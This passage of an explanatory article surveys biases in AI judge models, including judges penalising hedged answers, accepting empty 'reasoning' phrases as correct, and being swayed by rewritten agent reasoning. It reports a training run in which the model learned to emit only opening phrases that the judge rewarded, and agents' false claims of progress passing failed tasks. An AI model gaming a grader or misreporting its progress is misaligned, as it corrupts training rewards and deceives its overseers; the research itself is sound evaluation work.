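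GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of a set of correct answers without hedges, but only 73.7% of the same answers with hedges. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Hedges hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% without them and 87.0% with them. All these judges had the reference answer, so they didn't need hedges as a clue, as a judge who doesn't know the answer might.

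Such a penalty can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they contained hedges, 11.4% compared with 17.9% without. At these rates, if a model were right 80% of the time and hedged every answer, GPT-4o would accept about 61% of its answers. It would accept about 70% from a model that was right only 70% of the time but never hedged. If a developer used these grades as rewards, training would discourage hedging even where it was justified. The effect was smaller when GPT-4o compared two answers directly. When only the right answer contained a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%.

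Some judge models have also rewarded the appearance of reasoning when there was none. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding this in a failed training run. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that introduce a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested several judges with ten empty responses, some of them phrases about reasoning and others just a blank or a punctuation mark. On one broad set of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time. The rate was 10% for GPT-4o and below 1% for o1 and Claude 4. Blanks and punctuation were sometimes accepted too, so the weakness isn't specific to words about reasoning, but such words can make it worse. GPT-4o accepted the English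 phrases 22% to 29% of the time and the blanks and punctuation less than 10% of the time. Training seems to fix the problem. After they trained judges on 20,000 examples of opening sentences marked as wrong, the judges accepted almost none of the empty responses.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) placed a phrase similar to "wait", imitating a pause for thought, between two answers. Judge models trained to reason at length became more likely to prefer the second answer. The researchers attribute this to training that favours text resembling reasoning. A simpler explanation is that "wait" after the first answer suggests that someone is withdrawing it, so the judge models could be responding to the word's ordinary meaning.

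A more recent study, *Gaming the Judge* (2026), found that reflective wording had a relatively small effect compared with other cues. It rewrote the reasoning of AI agents on web tasks without changing their actions, and tested nine judges. Confident wording raised the rate at which judges passed failed tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points, and false claims of progress raised it more. The study may understate the influence of reflective words, because in the published example the original reasoning already began with a reflective phrase.

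Having a judge reason before it decides can reduce some biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this made judges more consistent on every bias it tested, including a preference for longer answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning first didn't reliably protect judges from empty responses and sometimes made them easier to fool. A judge's reasoning may also leave out what swayed it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) therefore proposes that a faithful judge should either ignore an irrelevant cue or acknowledge that the cue changed its verdict.

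### Scoring the steps instead of the words

A reader can also ignore the markers and judge whether each step of the reasoning follows, whether the alternatives were tested, and whether any check in the text could have failed.

Suppose a school needs the cheapest transport for 104 people. A coach has 48 seats and costs £400, and a minibus has 16 seats and costs £150. A model writes:

> The trip needs 104 seats. Hmm, two coaches have only 96, which isn't enough. I realize that we need three coaches, at £400 each, so the cost is £1,200. Wait, let me double-check. Three times £400 is £1,200. So the cheapest option is three coaches.

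Here is the same reasoning without the markers:

> The trip needs 104 seats. Two coaches have only 96, which isn't enough. We need three coaches, at £400 each, so the cost is £1,200. Three times £400 is £1,200. So the cheapest option is three coaches.

The first version sounds more careful, but both get the same poor scores. "We need three coaches" doesn't follow from "two coaches aren't enough", because a minibus could take the other eight people, an option the text never mentions. The check could have caught a multiplication error, but its result would have been the same whether or not three coaches were the cheapest option.

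A better answer needs no markers at all:

> Three coaches cost £1,200. Two coaches and one minibus have 112 seats and cost £950. One coach and four minibuses have 112 seats and cost £1,000. Seven minibuses have 112 seats and cost £1,050. So the cheapest option is two coaches and one minibus.

This version does well on all three questions, and the comparison could have favoured a different option. But the scores apply only to the argument, and the text could still be performative reasoning.

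The mistake in the first two versions is an omission, the kind that people and models find hardest to catch. Park and colleagues' readers reported an error in 39% of the chains with an omission, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact chains. Six models given the same task found 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. To notice an omission, a judge has to think of something that isn't in the text. Some of the omitted steps may also have seemed too obvious to state.

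A model judge can find more omissions when told what to look for, but a narrowly targeted prompt can also increase false alarms. When asked a general question about errors, the judge found 31% of the omissions. It found 79% when given a description of the types of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the intact chains in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the judge then flagged half of the intact chains.

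Suppose 20 of 100 chains leave out a necessary step and the other 80 are sound. With the description of error types, the judge would flag about 16 of the flawed chains and 16 of the sound ones. With the prompt aimed at omissions, it would flag 18 flawed chains and 40 sound ones, so it would find two more mistakes but raise 24 more false alarms.

A judge can also ignore a broken step because the final answer is correct, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight". Scoring the steps before looking at the answer might reduce this bias, but a judge that can solve the problem will often know the answer anyway.

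People who become more sceptical of an AI after checking its claims may still rely on its answers as much as before. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly.
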